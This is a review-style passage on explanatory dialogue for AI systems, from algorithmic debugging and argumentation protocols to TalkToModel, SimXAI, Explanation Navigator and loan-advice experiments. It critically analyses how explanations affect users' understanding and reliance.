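Xu and colleagues expected dialogue to do better as proof trees grew, but their largest tree had only 18 nodes. In a long chain of reasoning, asking "why" one step at a time could become tedious. In *Algorithmic program debugging* (1983), Shapiro studied how to shorten this kind of search.

An algorithmic debugger represents a run of a program as a tree. Each node is one call to a procedure, together with its result, and the node's children are the calls that it made. The debugger asks the programmer whether the results at particular nodes are right. It looks for a node whose result is wrong although the results of all its children are right, which Caballero, Riesco and Silva call a buggy node in *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging*. Because the calls it made returned the right results, the error must be in that procedure's own code. In a proof tree,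 the equivalent is a false conclusion drawn from true conditions, which points to a bad rule, or a false statement with no conditions under it, which points to a false fact.

The debugger can ask its questions in any order, such as from the bottom of the tree up or from the wrong result at the top down. Shapiro's more efficient strategy, divide-and-query, picks a node with about half of the remaining suspect nodes at or below it. If the result there is wrong, the bug is at that node or below it. If the result is right, the debugger removes that node and everything below it from the search. Either way, one question eliminates about half the suspects.

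Suppose a chain of reasoning has 64 steps, each depending on the one before, and the user knows the final conclusion is wrong. If the fault is equally likely to be at any step, working back from the conclusion one step at a time takes about 32 questions on average and 63 at worst. Divide-and-query starts with the middle of the chain, and each answer halves the number of steps that could contain the fault, so it always takes six questions.

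Halving the search saves fewer questions in a tree that branches. Suppose a tree has 63 nodes on six levels, and every node above the bottom has two children. Walking down takes at most two questions at each of the five levels below the top, or ten in all. No strategy based on yes-or-no questions can guarantee fewer than six, because five answers can distinguish only 32 possibilities. Halving therefore helps most when the reasoning is deep and narrow.

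The why/why-not protocol works down from a conclusion to the facts behind it. Branching adds few questions, because each reply shows all the conditions of a rule at once and the listener can pick out the one they dispute. Deeper chains take more questions. If the two sides disagree about the fact at the bottom of the 64-step chain, the dialogue needs 64 "why" questions to reach it.

Divide-and-query has a drawback for explanatory dialogues. A question from the middle of a long proof can be hard to answer when the user doesn't know what the statement is for. *Divide-and-query and subterm dependency tracking in the Mercury declarative debugger* (MacLarty, Somogyi and Brown, 2005) lists difficult questions among the reasons that few programmers used declarative debuggers. When a user walks down the proof instead, each question arises from the last answer, so the context is already clear. As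 a compromise, the debugger for the language Mercury lets the programmer mark which part of a result is wrong, then jumps to the computation that produced that part. The physician with the readmission score could have used something similar, marking the count of six admissions as suspicious and skipping everything else that went into the score.

Algorithmic debugging can find the fault itself, which the Covid protocol cannot, but only because it assumes that the person answering is always right. If the fault lies below the middle step of the 64-step chain and an expert approves that step by mistake, the debugger discards the half that contains the fault and identifies a correct step as faulty.

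### Disagreements about what a program did

Xu and colleagues adapted their protocol from one in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022), which was written for programs that act as well as reason. These "belief-desire-intention" programs, which control robots among other things, choose actions by matching their stored beliefs and goals against a library of plans.

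The example is a planetary rover with four plans. The plans are to accept a request for a rock sample, drive to a waypoint if the terrain is safe, drive on to the sampling site if the terrain is still safe, and drill. Each plan lists the beliefs it requires, the beliefs it changes and any action it takes, and priorities decide between plans when several apply at once. The rover repeatedly takes in new information, selects a plan and carries it out. Even this short task, with two drives and one drilling, produces a log of 13 entries.

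Suppose the rover stops at the waypoint when an engineer expected it to drill. Perhaps its sensors stopped reporting safe terrain, or it lacked the plan for the second drive, or a different plan took priority. The engineer and the rover each have a step-by-step account of what should have happened. In the dialogue, they share these accounts a little at a time until they find where the two differ or establish that they are the same. If there are several disagreements, they settle one and start again.

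Dennis and Oren proved properties of the dialogue and implemented it, but did not test it with users. Other projects have used the same kind of log to answer questions. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019) adapted debugging tools for agent programs to answer end users' why-questions, in response to calls for robots to have a "why did you do that?" button. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari answer questions about why a program did one thing rather than another. Miller found that people usually have this kind of contrast in mind when they ask why.

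In *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2021), a user can challenge a plan before anyone carries it out. The planner justifies each action with an argument. The argument for picking up block A from block B, for instance, is that A must be on B and have nothing on top of it, and that both conditions hold at that point in the plan. The user can question any premise, but the planner checks the objection against its own model of the world. If that model wrongly records that nothing is on top of A, the planner will reject a correct objection. A user who can see the actual blocks could still spot the false premise, because it is explicit in the argument, but she would have to trust what she sees over the planner's reply.

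### Experiments with arguments in place of proofs

Large databases that combine several sources often contain contradictions, so there may be good grounds both for and against a system's answer. Several researchers have treated explanation in such cases as an exchange of arguments, and two groups have run experiments comparing such an exchange with a single explanation.

Hecham, Arioua and colleagues used a cautious method of reasoning in *An empirical evaluation of argumentation in explaining inconsistency tolerant query answering*. The system considers every way of removing just enough facts to make the database consistent, and accepts an answer only if it follows from the remaining facts in every case. The researchers invented absurd examples so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. In one, Jude is a snake and Jude is a puma, although nothing can be both. Snakes wear sunglasses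 and pumas wear running shoes. Asked whether Jude wears sunglasses, the system answers no, because the claim that Jude is a snake might be false.

One group of participants saw a one-line explanation, for example, that Jude is a puma. The other group read a scripted conversation in which Alice objects that Jude is a snake and Bob replies that Jude cannot be both. Everyone then answered a new question about the same facts, such as whether Jude wears running shoes. The answer to that question is again no, for the same reason. Each participant did this for seven databases.

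In the first experiment, with 84 first-year computer science students, the conversation made no difference. The one-line group got 69.3% of the answers right and the conversation group 67.1%. Some participants objected that Bob had asserted that Jude was a puma, which nobody could know. The researchers rewrote the conversations so that Bob said "possibly", and ran a second experiment with 38 new students. The one-line group scored 58.5% and the conversation group 77.3%, a significant difference (*p* = 0.0012).

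Hecham and colleagues conclude that dialogue works better as long as it makes the explainer's intent clear, but there are reasons to be more cautious. The rewritten conversation about Jude also gained a sentence saying that, since both possibilities are open, it is safer to assume that Jude is not wearing sunglasses. This nearly states the general principle participants needed for the test question, and the one-line explanation had no equivalent. About half of the change between the experiments came from the one-line group doing worse than its predecessor. The *p*-value matches a test that treats all 266 answers as independent, but they came from 38 people who gave seven each, so it probably overstates the evidence. Finally, as the researchers point out, neither group interacted with anything; both saw static explanations, one of which was written as a conversation.

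Such arguments might also help an expert by showing which records conflict. *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation* (Ho and Schlobach, 2025) gives the example of a dispute over whether a man called Victor is a researcher. One side argues that he teaches a graduate course, which makes him a full professor and therefore a researcher. The other side objects that he is a teaching assistant on an undergraduate course, and teaching assistants cannot be researchers. The first side replies that he also teaches that undergraduate course, which makes him a lecturer, and lecturers cannot be teaching assistants. The objector gives up, but could have defended the opposite conclusion just as well, so the system reports only that Victor is *possibly* a researcher. Someone who knows the department could tell which of the three records is out of date, perhaps one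 from Victor's student days.

*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets users raise objections themselves. The user can query a claim or object to it, and the system can support a claim or object to the user's argument. Either can also signal understanding. The stated aim is for the user to understand the decision from the system's point of view, whether or not they agree with it. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every dialogue ends successfully.

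"Successful" here means that the decision follows from the user's picture of the system's knowledge once that picture includes the premises the system has offered and drops whatever conflicts with them. In the paper's worked example, the user's last argument is an objection to one of the system's premises. The system has no counterargument, so it says that it understands, the user says the same, and the dialogue ends. Updating the user's picture then removes the rule behind the objection. This makes sense if the goal is to learn how the system reasons, but somebody looking for faults would want to keep the objection, since it is the one point the system could not answer.

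The same issue affects the paper's simulations, which measured how similar the user's knowledge became to the system's. Dialogue raised similarity more than a single explanation did in nearly all settings, but similarity would have risen in the same way if the system's premises had been false.

Vasileiou and colleagues ran an experiment with 100 people recruited online, 97 of whom finished. Participants had to work out why a household robot called Roomie was disconnected from the internet. One group of 49 received a single explanation, computed from what they had already learned from the story. The other 48 could choose from four questions and stop whenever they liked. Everyone then answered four multiple-choice test questions, with a bonus for correct answers, and rated their satisfaction.

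| Group | People | Correct answers (of 4) | Satisfaction (of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, everyone | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, one question asked | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, more than one asked | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The gap in correct answers is very large, but the group given a single explanation scored suspiciously low. They averaged 0.30 correct answers, while random guessing among the four options for each question would average one. Something in the story or the explanation must have led them towards wrong options. A static explanation that covered all four of Roomie's problems would have been a fairer comparison, since people who asked more questions also received more information. Those people chose to ask several questions, so they may have been more careful to begin with. Roomie's explanations were also always correct,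 so the test measured how well people absorbed them, and nobody had a chance to catch a mistake.

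## TalkToModel: questioning a trained classifier in plain language

MYCIN and the Covid Advice System could answer a why-question by displaying a rule, because people had written their rules. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as patients who are likely or unlikely to have diabetes, and one that learned from data has no such rules to display. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs fit a set of past cases. The result is in effect a long formula that turns a patient's record into a probability. Someone could print every step of the arithmetic, but few steps would mean anything to a physician.

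People usually answer questions about a trained classifier with separate explanation methods, which run the model on altered records and summarise how its output changes. People without training in machine learning often don't know which method to use or how to read the result. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presented a system that takes questions in ordinary English, picks the method and writes the answer.

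A bare list of the inputs that influenced a prediction is not much help. *What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026) describes a tool that the Swedish public employment service introduced in 2020 to predict whether a jobseeker will find work within six months. The tool lists ten factors that influenced each assessment, such as city of residence, but doesn't show how they influenced it. One caseworker complained that they couldn't tell what had decided the assessment.

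### Three kinds of answer about one patient

Suppose a classifier gives a woman a 70% probability of diabetes, when the average across all patients is 35%. Her glucose reading is 150, her body mass index (BMI) is 34 and her blood pressure is 68. She or her doctor could get three kinds of explanation.

- A *feature attribution* divides the prediction among the inputs, which researchers call features. It might report that glucose added 22 percentage points to the average, BMI added 9, age added 6 and blood pressure subtracted 2, which makes 70.
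- A *counterfactual explanation* gives a small change that would alter the outcome. With a glucose reading of 118, for example, the model would give 46% and predict no diabetes.
- A *what-if query* lets the user choose the change. The doctor asks about a BMI of 29, and the model still gives 70%.

The attribution and the what-if answer can both be right, even though BMI added 9 points and lowering it by five makes no difference. The attribution compares this woman with patients in general, and the model may give a lower risk estimate only for people with a BMI below 27.

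A what-if query reruns the model on the changed record, so its answer is exactly what the model would output. It does not predict what would happen to the patient, because her glucose would probably change too if she lost weight. A program can check a counterfactual the same way. An attribution is usually an estimate, and different methods can produce different ones. LIME creates many variations on the record and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs for them. SHAP estimates how much each feature changes the output on average when it is added to different combinations of the others. Unlike MYCIN's trace, neither method reports the steps that the model went through.

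### From a typed question to a worded answer

TalkToModel first uses a language model called T5 to translate the user's question into a formal query. If a user asks for the three most important features for people older than thirty-five, the query is "filter age greater than 35 and topk 3". Slack and colleagues trained T5 on examples generated from 687 templates, typically 20,000 to 40,000 examples for each dataset. The software blocks any output that is not a valid query.

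A query can be valid but not match the user's question. To test the translation, the researchers had crowd workers rephrase questions about three datasets. The best version of T5 produced exactly the right query for 76.8% of the questions about diabetes, 66.4% of those about reoffending and 63.5% of those about credit. For questions that combined operations in ways absent from the training examples, the figures were 51.2%, 24.1% and 44.6%.

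Next, the system runs the query on the data and the model. It can select a group of patients, change their values, list predictions, compute attributions or find counterfactuals. Some operations use earlier turns, so "what if they were twenty years older?" applies to the patients the user has just asked about.

If the query needs an attribution, TalkToModel computes five, four with different settings of LIME and one with SHAP, and keeps the most faithful. It tests them by adding small random changes to the features that each one ranks highest. If those features really matter, the prediction should move a lot. For a model *f*, a record *x* and a set of features *S*, the score is

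fudge(*S*) = average of | *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with random changes to the features in *S*) |

over 10,000 random draws. The faithfulness of an attribution is the sum of these scores for its top feature, its top two, and so on up to half of all the features:

faithfulness = fudge(top 1) + fudge(top 2) + … + fudge(top *K*).

Suppose there are four features, so *K* is 2. One method ranks glucose first and BMI second, and another ranks age first and blood pressure second. Disturbing glucose moves the prediction by 6 points on average, and disturbing glucose and BMI together moves it by 7, for a total of 13. Disturbing age moves it by 1, and disturbing age and blood pressure together moves it by 2, for a total of 3. The system therefore uses the first method.

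This score depends only on which features an attribution ranks highest. An attribution that ranked the features correctly but wrongly showed high glucose lowering the risk would score just as well, although a physician looking for a fault would need to know the direction. The selected attribution is also only the best of five candidates, all of which may be poor. Slack and colleagues found that their selection outperformed the individual methods on a standard benchmark. On the diabetes data, changing the features it ranked highest moved predictions by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.083 for SHAP and about 0.07 for LIME. This is unsurprising because the benchmark measures nearly the same thing that the selection maximises.

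Finally, TalkToModel puts the results into prewritten sentences, which prevents a language model from inventing content. The sentences also repeat the query's conditions, such as "on data with age greater than 30", so an attentive user can notice when the system has answered a different question from the one they asked.

### Health workers and machine-learning professionals

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular point-and-click dashboard that offers similar analyses. They recruited 45 health workers, including doctors, pharmacists and dentists as well as project managers and medical scribes. Almost all of them had, at most, read articles about machine learning. Another 13 participants were machine-learning professionals with graduate-level training.

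Everyone answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes classifier, five with each interface, in random order. One question asked whether glucose was more important than age for a particular prediction. Others asked what the model would predict if a patient's BMI fell by five, and how many people the model wrongly predicted to have diabetes. Participants could also say that they couldn't determine the answer. The table's last column is the product of the two before it.

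| Group | Interface | Gave an answer | Correct when they answered | Correct out of all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health workers | Dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% | 49% |
| Health workers | TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% | 79% |
| Machine-learning professionals | Dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% | 46% |
| Machine-learning professionals | TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% | 94% |

The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. Of the health workers, 82% found the conversation easier, 78% felt more confident in their answers and 73% said they would be more likely to use it. Only 7 of the 13 professionals said the same about using it, even though they had made no mistakes with it. One professional said they would almost always rather look at the data.

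These differences are large, but much of the difficulty with the dashboard was in navigating it. Nearly half of the errors participants made with it were on two questions about the top features for an individual prediction, because they had to find the right tab, select the right patient and sort the features themselves. With TalkToModel, they could type the question almost as the researchers had worded it.

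A person can answer questions about a model correctly without finding its faults. Suppose a hospital's software records a missing blood pressure reading as 0, and the classifier has learned to treat 0 as a sign of low risk. TalkToModel could correctly report that blood pressure is the third most important feature, that it lowered a certain patient's predicted risk, and that raising it to 80 would increase that risk. A participant who copied down all three answers would get full marks and miss the fault. To find it, they would have to look at the patient's record and realise that no living person has a blood pressure of 0. A physician would see that at once, but no task in the study required participants to check the record.

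One of TalkToModel's operations comes closer to fault-finding. When a user asks what kinds of patient the model gets wrong, the system searches past cases with known outcomes for groups with many errors. In a sample conversation about patients over 30, it finds a group of 53 people with a particular combination of BMI, glucose and family history, and reports that the model was wrong about 62.3% of them. An expert could then ask why the model makes so many errors in this group. The search can also find groups whose error rates are high only by chance, and another group in the same answer contains only two people. Participants in the study were not asked to use this operation.

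Slack and colleagues warned that making models easier to question could give people without technical expertise "a false sense of trust" in those models. They did not measure trust in the model or reliance on its predictions, but later experiments with chat interfaces have.

### Learning to predict the model

Asking people to predict what the model will do after the explanations are removed is a stricter test than asking them to look up answers. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* used this test to compare a dialogue with a static report containing the same kinds of explanation. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the dialogue, participants clicked on prepared questions, which ruled out errors in interpreting what they asked.

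Participants first guessed the incomes of ten people without help. They then studied ten more cases with explanations and, after each one, predicted the model's output for a slightly altered version. Finally, they predicted the model's output for each of the original ten people.

The two groups started out about equal, but the dialogue group did better in the final test (*p* = 0.004). The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of the dialogue group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the report group about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The groups did not differ significantly in their predictions during the learning phase, in how well they thought they understood the model, or in their confidence.

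The analysis covers only 107 of the 200 people recruited. The researchers removed those who rushed, failed attention checks or did not finish. They also removed anyone who cited "work-life balance" to justify a final prediction, because it was a random attribute they had added that had no effect on the model. Such a person may not have been paying attention, but may also have misunderstood the explanations, and the study was trying to measure how well people understood them.

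Participants who asked more about individual features, such as what would happen if one value changed, tended to understand the model better (a correlation of 0.51). This doesn't show that the questions helped, because careful people may ask more questions. Oddly, both the best and the worst performers rated questions about changing a value least useful.

The researchers had first tried the diabetes data on 80 computer science students, who found the medical features so unfamiliar that some searched online or guessed. A physician would not have had that problem. But even a perfect score on this test would not show that someone could find the model's faults, because a person can predict a model's mistakes without recognising them as mistakes.

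### Replacing the conversation but not the explanations

TalkToModel handled follow-up questions unreliably. In one exchange, a user asks what the model would predict if a patient's glucose were 50, and then asks "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel leaves glucose at 50, sets the patient's BMI to 105 and predicts diabetes. The answer mentions the BMI, so a careful user could catch the mistake, but anyone who read only the prediction would wrongly conclude that the model predicts diabetes at a glucose level of 105.

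This example comes from *SIMXAI*, in which Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced TalkToModel's translator, dialogue rules and prewritten sentences with a single language model. The language model reads the whole conversation, calls one of a fixed set of functions and puts the result into words. The classifier and the explanation methods stay the same.

Thirty people without specialist knowledge used both versions on the diabetes data, answering nine questions with each. Some questions were designed to depend on the one before. Average accuracy was 59.0% with the original and 92.1% with SimXAI, excluding questions that participants marked as unanswerable. It was 53.3% and 84.1% if those are counted as wrong. Participants also needed fewer messages with SimXAI (10.0 against 12.4), and 24 of the 30 preferred it.

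The original TalkToModel's 59.0% is far below the 91.8% that health workers reached with it in the earlier study. The questions and participants differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But TalkToModel evidently did much better when each question made sense on its own, and most questions in explanatory dialogue make sense only in context.

Flexible wording can introduce errors that prewritten sentences avoid. In a separate check of 71 answers, 6% to 9% were not fully supported by what the function had returned. Nguyen and colleagues stress that they measured only whether the wording matched the function's output. If SHAP gives a misleading attribution, SimXAI can report it accurately and still mislead the user.

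### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

People can also misread a sound explanation, even when the system has interpreted the question correctly and reported the explanation accurately. For example, the woman's blood pressure of 68 subtracted 2 points from her risk. Her doctor might conclude that the model treats high blood pressure as protective, and report a fault. But the model may have lowered her risk because her blood pressure is *low*, which would be medically sensible. The attribution gives the effect of her current value, not of a higher one. A what-if query would settle the matter if the doctor realised it was needed.

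In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) found that people often don't realise this. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Participants saw an attribution, a counterfactual and curves showing how the score would change as each feature varied and the others stayed fixed. They had little trouble reading what each explanation showed, but when asked for something it did not show, they usually worked out an answer anyway. Four used the attribution to decide whether increasing a feature would raise the score. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones, and all nine judged importance from the shape of the curves.

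Seeing all three explanations together did not reliably help. Participants tended to settle on a favourite and either treat the others as confirmation or ignore them if they conflicted with it. An ordinary chat system that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either, because it never pointed out that the earlier inference was unsound.

Explanation Navigator adds that step. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If not, it explains why and shows one that can. Xuan and colleagues tested it online with 316 people, again mostly without technical backgrounds. One group saw only the explanation. A second could chat with a version that pointed out an explanation's limits but offered no alternative, and a third used the full system. Half of each group worked with attributions and half with curves.

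Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without using the chat. For six of these, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people gave that answer.

| Group | Attribution | Curves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chat that pointed out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

A group could score well here by answering "cannot tell" to everything, just as a user who rejects every output catches every error. The other four questions check for this, because the explanation did answer them. With attributions, accuracy on those four was 67.6% in the explanation-only group and 80.4% with the full system. With curves, it was 13.4 percentage points higher with the full system. So people using the full system were better at telling which questions the explanation answered.

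The comparison with the explanation-only group is still biased in favor of the chat, because the chat groups spent about six minutes longer on the study and had instructions to find out what the explanation could and could not show. The two chat groups had the same instructions and took about the same time, which makes the further gain from the full system more convincing. Even so, users of the full system missed more than a third of the questions that their explanation could not answer.

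### Arguments for orthopaedic surgeons

This work rarely involves specialists, but Berman ran a design workshop with orthopaedic surgeons. His doctoral thesis began with how people, including medical experts, explain their judgements in conversation. They often give a claim and a reason but leave out the general premise that connects the two. A surgeon might say that a patient will probably have less pain after an operation because she doesn't smoke, without adding that non-smokers tend to recover better.

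Berman's method generates explanations of this form from generalised linear models. These models multiply each feature by a fixed weight, add up the results and convert the total into a prediction. A program can therefore read each feature's contribution from the weights instead of estimating it as LIME does. Berman proves that, under stated assumptions, the premise a listener would naturally fill in matches how the model uses the feature. This addresses the problem that Xuan and colleagues found.

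He applied the method to a decision-support system for spinal surgery. In the workshop, users seemed to find the explanations informative and to be able to interpret them correctly. Neither finding measures error detection, but a surgeon who understands that the model predicts better outcomes for non-smokers can compare that with what she knows, much as the physician in the TEIRESIAS session judged one rule at a time. The method requires a model simple enough to read, and Slack and colleagues note that models too complex to read are often more accurate.

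## Loan and bike-rental experiments: chat compared with static explanations

TalkToModel's users answered questions about a classifier but did not have to decide when to follow or overrule its advice. Two later experiments came closer to testing that decision. In one, people judged loan applications with advice from a program that was wrong for three in ten applicants. In the other, people predicted bike rentals with a model that the researchers had deliberately trained badly so that it would have faults to find. Both experiments compared a chat with another way of explaining the same model.

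Earlier studies had already given reasons for doubt. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Making the model clearer did not help them catch its large mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) found that even data scientists often misread the tools meant to explain models. According to *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), participants in that study typically did not use the tools as the designers had intended. A chat might reduce misreading, since users can ask what a chart means, but it might also make a bad prediction sound more convincing.

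### Deciding twice about each loan

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment with 306 people recruited online. Each person saw ten loan applications, with eleven details about each applicant, such as income, loan amount and credit history. For each one, they first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy and named the three details that mattered most to them. Then they saw the program's prediction and could change their answer.

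In a pilot, 20 people working without advice judged about 60% of these loans correctly. The researchers chose the ten cases so that the program would be right on seven, so its advice was useful but unsafe to follow blindly. The program made two of its three wrong predictions with high confidence.

Most participants could also look at five kinds of explanation. TalkToModel also offered three of them: a SHAP attribution, a counterfactual and a what-if query. The fourth was a partial dependence plot, which shows how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. The fifth was a path through a decision tree, a series of tests (such as whether the applicant's income is above a certain amount) that ends in the prediction.

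The decision path may not have been faithful. The program was an XGBoost classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, but the path seems to have come from a single tree built with different software. If so, it showed steps that could lead to the prediction rather than the steps the program took.

The five groups differed only in how they got their explanations.

- The control group (61 people) saw the advice with no explanation.
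- The dashboard group (61) could open each explanation in its own tab.
- The button-chat group (62) picked questions from menus, and a scripted assistant replied.
- The evaluative-chat group (61) used the same assistant, which also steered them towards the three details they had named and compared these with the program's reasons.
- The agent group (61) could type anything. GPT-4 interpreted the question, ran the relevant explanation method and put the result into words.

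He and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses about the first four groups before collecting data. They added the agent group as a follow-up and recruited it separately, so some of its differences from the others could be due to who signed up.

### Measuring whether people switch at the right time

If someone decides that an applicant is creditworthy and the program then predicts the same, the person agrees with the advice but has not relied on it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed two measures that count only the cases where the person and the program initially disagreed. When they disagree on a yes-or-no decision, one of them must be right.

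- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases where the person switched to the advice, out of those where the person was wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases where the person kept their own answer, out of those where the person was right and the advice was wrong.

A perfect user scores 1 on both. Suppose Anna gets six of the ten loans right on her own and disagrees with the program about five. The program is right about three of these, and she switches to its answer on two, so her RAIR is 2/3, or 0.67. She is right about the other two but keeps her answer on only one, so her RSR is 1/2, or 0.5. She finishes with seven correct answers, the same number she would have had by accepting all of the program's answers.

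Anna and the program also made the same mistake about one loan. Without help, an expert is unlikely to catch a mistake that she shares with the program, yet neither score would have risen if an explanation had led Anna to notice this one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists eight possible combinations of first decision, advice and final decision, and these two scores use only four. The catch rate, unlike these two scores, counts shared mistakes.

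RSR is also based on very few cases in this experiment. The program gave wrong advice in only three cases, and Anna's first answer was right in two of them, so she could only score 0, 0.5 or 1. Averages over about 60 people are more informative, but individual scores vary widely.

### More agreement, but no better judgement

The first four columns of results come from the study. The last two, the catch rate and the false alarm rate, are calculated here from its published averages.

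| Group | Minutes spent | Accuracy | RAIR | RSR | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 22 | 62% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 30% | 24% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 15% | 14% |
| Button chat | 52 | 67% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 13% | 10% |
| Evaluative chat | 45 | 64% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 15% | 15% |
| Agent | 62 | 63% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 7% | 13% |

The calculation works because everyone saw the same seven right and three wrong predictions. On average, people in the dashboard group ended up agreeing with the program about 8.6 loans and getting 6.5 right. A person gets a loan right either by accepting right advice or by rejecting wrong advice. If they accept *x* pieces of right advice and *y* pieces of wrong advice, then

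*x* + *y* = 8.6 and *x* + (3 − *y*) = 6.5.

This gives *x* = 6.05 and *y* = 2.55. On average, they therefore rejected 0.45 of the three wrong predictions (15%) and 0.95 of the seven right ones (14%). Rounding in the published averages could move the catch rates by up to about two percentage points.

People with the dashboard rejected wrong predictions about as often as right ones. The control group was only slightly better at telling them apart, rejecting 30% of wrong predictions and 24% of right ones. Explanations made people accept more of both. Every group finished below the 70% accuracy it would have reached by accepting every prediction, and the differences in accuracy between groups were not statistically significant.

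The effects on reliance were large, as measured by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, a *d* of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The published averages imply that explanations raised agreement with the program by a *d* of 0.7 to 1.0 compared with the control group. RSR fell by about 0.6 with the dashboard and 1.2 with the agent. RAIR was significantly higher than in the control group only with the button chat, where *d* was about 0.6. That result is shaky because the overall test for RAIR (*p* = 0.026) was not significant at the threshold of 0.0125, which the researchers had set to allow for testing four hypotheses.

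The button chat and the dashboard gave access to the same five explanations, so comparing them shows what conversation added, which the comparisons with the control group can't show. Neither RAIR nor RSR differed significantly between the two. The difference in RSR was −0.06 (95% interval roughly −0.21 to 0.09), so the chat could have made over-reliance noticeably worse or slightly better.

The tests give little support for the abstract's claim that the chat produced better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. Self-rated understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two scripted chats. He and colleagues measured trust with three scales from a standard questionnaire. Only the scale for how understandable and predictable the program seemed showed a significant effect, with higher ratings from the dashboard and scripted-chat groups than from the control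 group. The chat groups' ratings on that scale were slightly higher than the dashboard group's, but not significantly. Participants' general tendency to trust automated systems mattered much more, and correlated at 0.77 with their trust in this one.

### The language-model agent

When the advice was wrong, people who used the agent kept a correct first answer only 11% of the time on average, compared with 29% for the dashboard group, a significant difference (*d* about 0.5). The button-chat group averaged 23%, but He and colleagues did not find its difference from the agent group significant. Their data are therefore stronger evidence that the agent increased over-reliance compared with a dashboard than compared with a simpler chat.

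The agent group sent 1,946 messages, about three per loan, and looked at attributions, counterfactuals and what-if answers more often than people who used the scripted chats. They took 62 minutes on average, nearly three times as long as the control group, and their accuracy was one percentage point higher.

The agent group also did significantly worse than the other three groups with explanations on the study's objective measure of understanding. This measured how well the three details people said had influenced their decision matched the program's ranking of features. The test statistic implies that the type of interface accounted for about 5% of the variation in scores.

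However, this is a doubtful measure of understanding. A loan officer who thinks the program gives too much weight to income will name other details and score badly, even if she understands the program perfectly. People who scored well agreed with the program more often (a correlation of 0.47), as one would expect if the score partly reflects adopting the program's priorities. Strangely, members of the agent group followed the program more than most while giving reasons less like the program's.

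*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) can't count as independent confirmation of these results until somebody explains why so many of its statistics match the loan study's. It reports that 57 people checked alerts about attacks on drones, using either no explanation, a dashboard or a language-model chat. Its averages, spreads and test statistics for agreement, switching, RAIR and RSR are identical to two decimal places to those of the loan study's control, dashboard and agent groups. The test statistic for accuracy is also identical, although two of the three averages behind it are different. Two experiments with different tasks and different numbers of people would almost never produce such a match.

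Other studies do support the broader finding that explanations increase acceptance of both right and wrong advice, though these studies tested static explanations. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing examples had higher RAIR than people who saw only which features mattered, but lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without written explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. The difference was not significant, so written explanations neither measurably helped nor clearly hindered people in catching errors.

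### Was it an illusion of understanding?

He et al. attribute the over-reliance to the illusion of explanatory depth, a bias that Rozenblit and Keil described in 2002. People think they know how everyday objects such as zips and bicycles work until somebody asks them for a detailed explanation. When they try to give one, they notice the gaps in their knowledge and become less confident, as *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts.

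Something similar can happen with explanations of AI systems. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues asked people to rate how well they understood a model, then had them apply that understanding. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), applying it consistently lowered their ratings. If the same holds for the loan chat, a user would read several fluent answers, feel that she understood the program, and see no need to check whether it was right about this applicant.

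He and colleagues inferred the illusion rather than measuring it. Participants rated their understanding of the program only once, after the last loan. To measure the illusion, the researchers would have needed to ask participants how well they understood the program, have them explain it or predict its output, and then ask again.

The main evidence for the inference is that people who felt they understood the influential features better also had lower RSR (a correlation of −0.29). But the study's objective measure of understanding had almost the same correlation with RSR, −0.30. If that measure is sound, people who did understand over-relied as much as people who only felt they did, so the illusion does not explain the result. If it mainly reflects agreement with the program, there is no good way to separate real understanding from the illusion in this study.

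The agent group is also hard to fit into this account. Its members relied on the program's wrong advice the most, but on average they reported slightly less trust in the program than people with the dashboard did. This was true on all three trust scales, although the differences were not significant. If the agent's fluency had created a stronger illusion, its users should have reported more trust.

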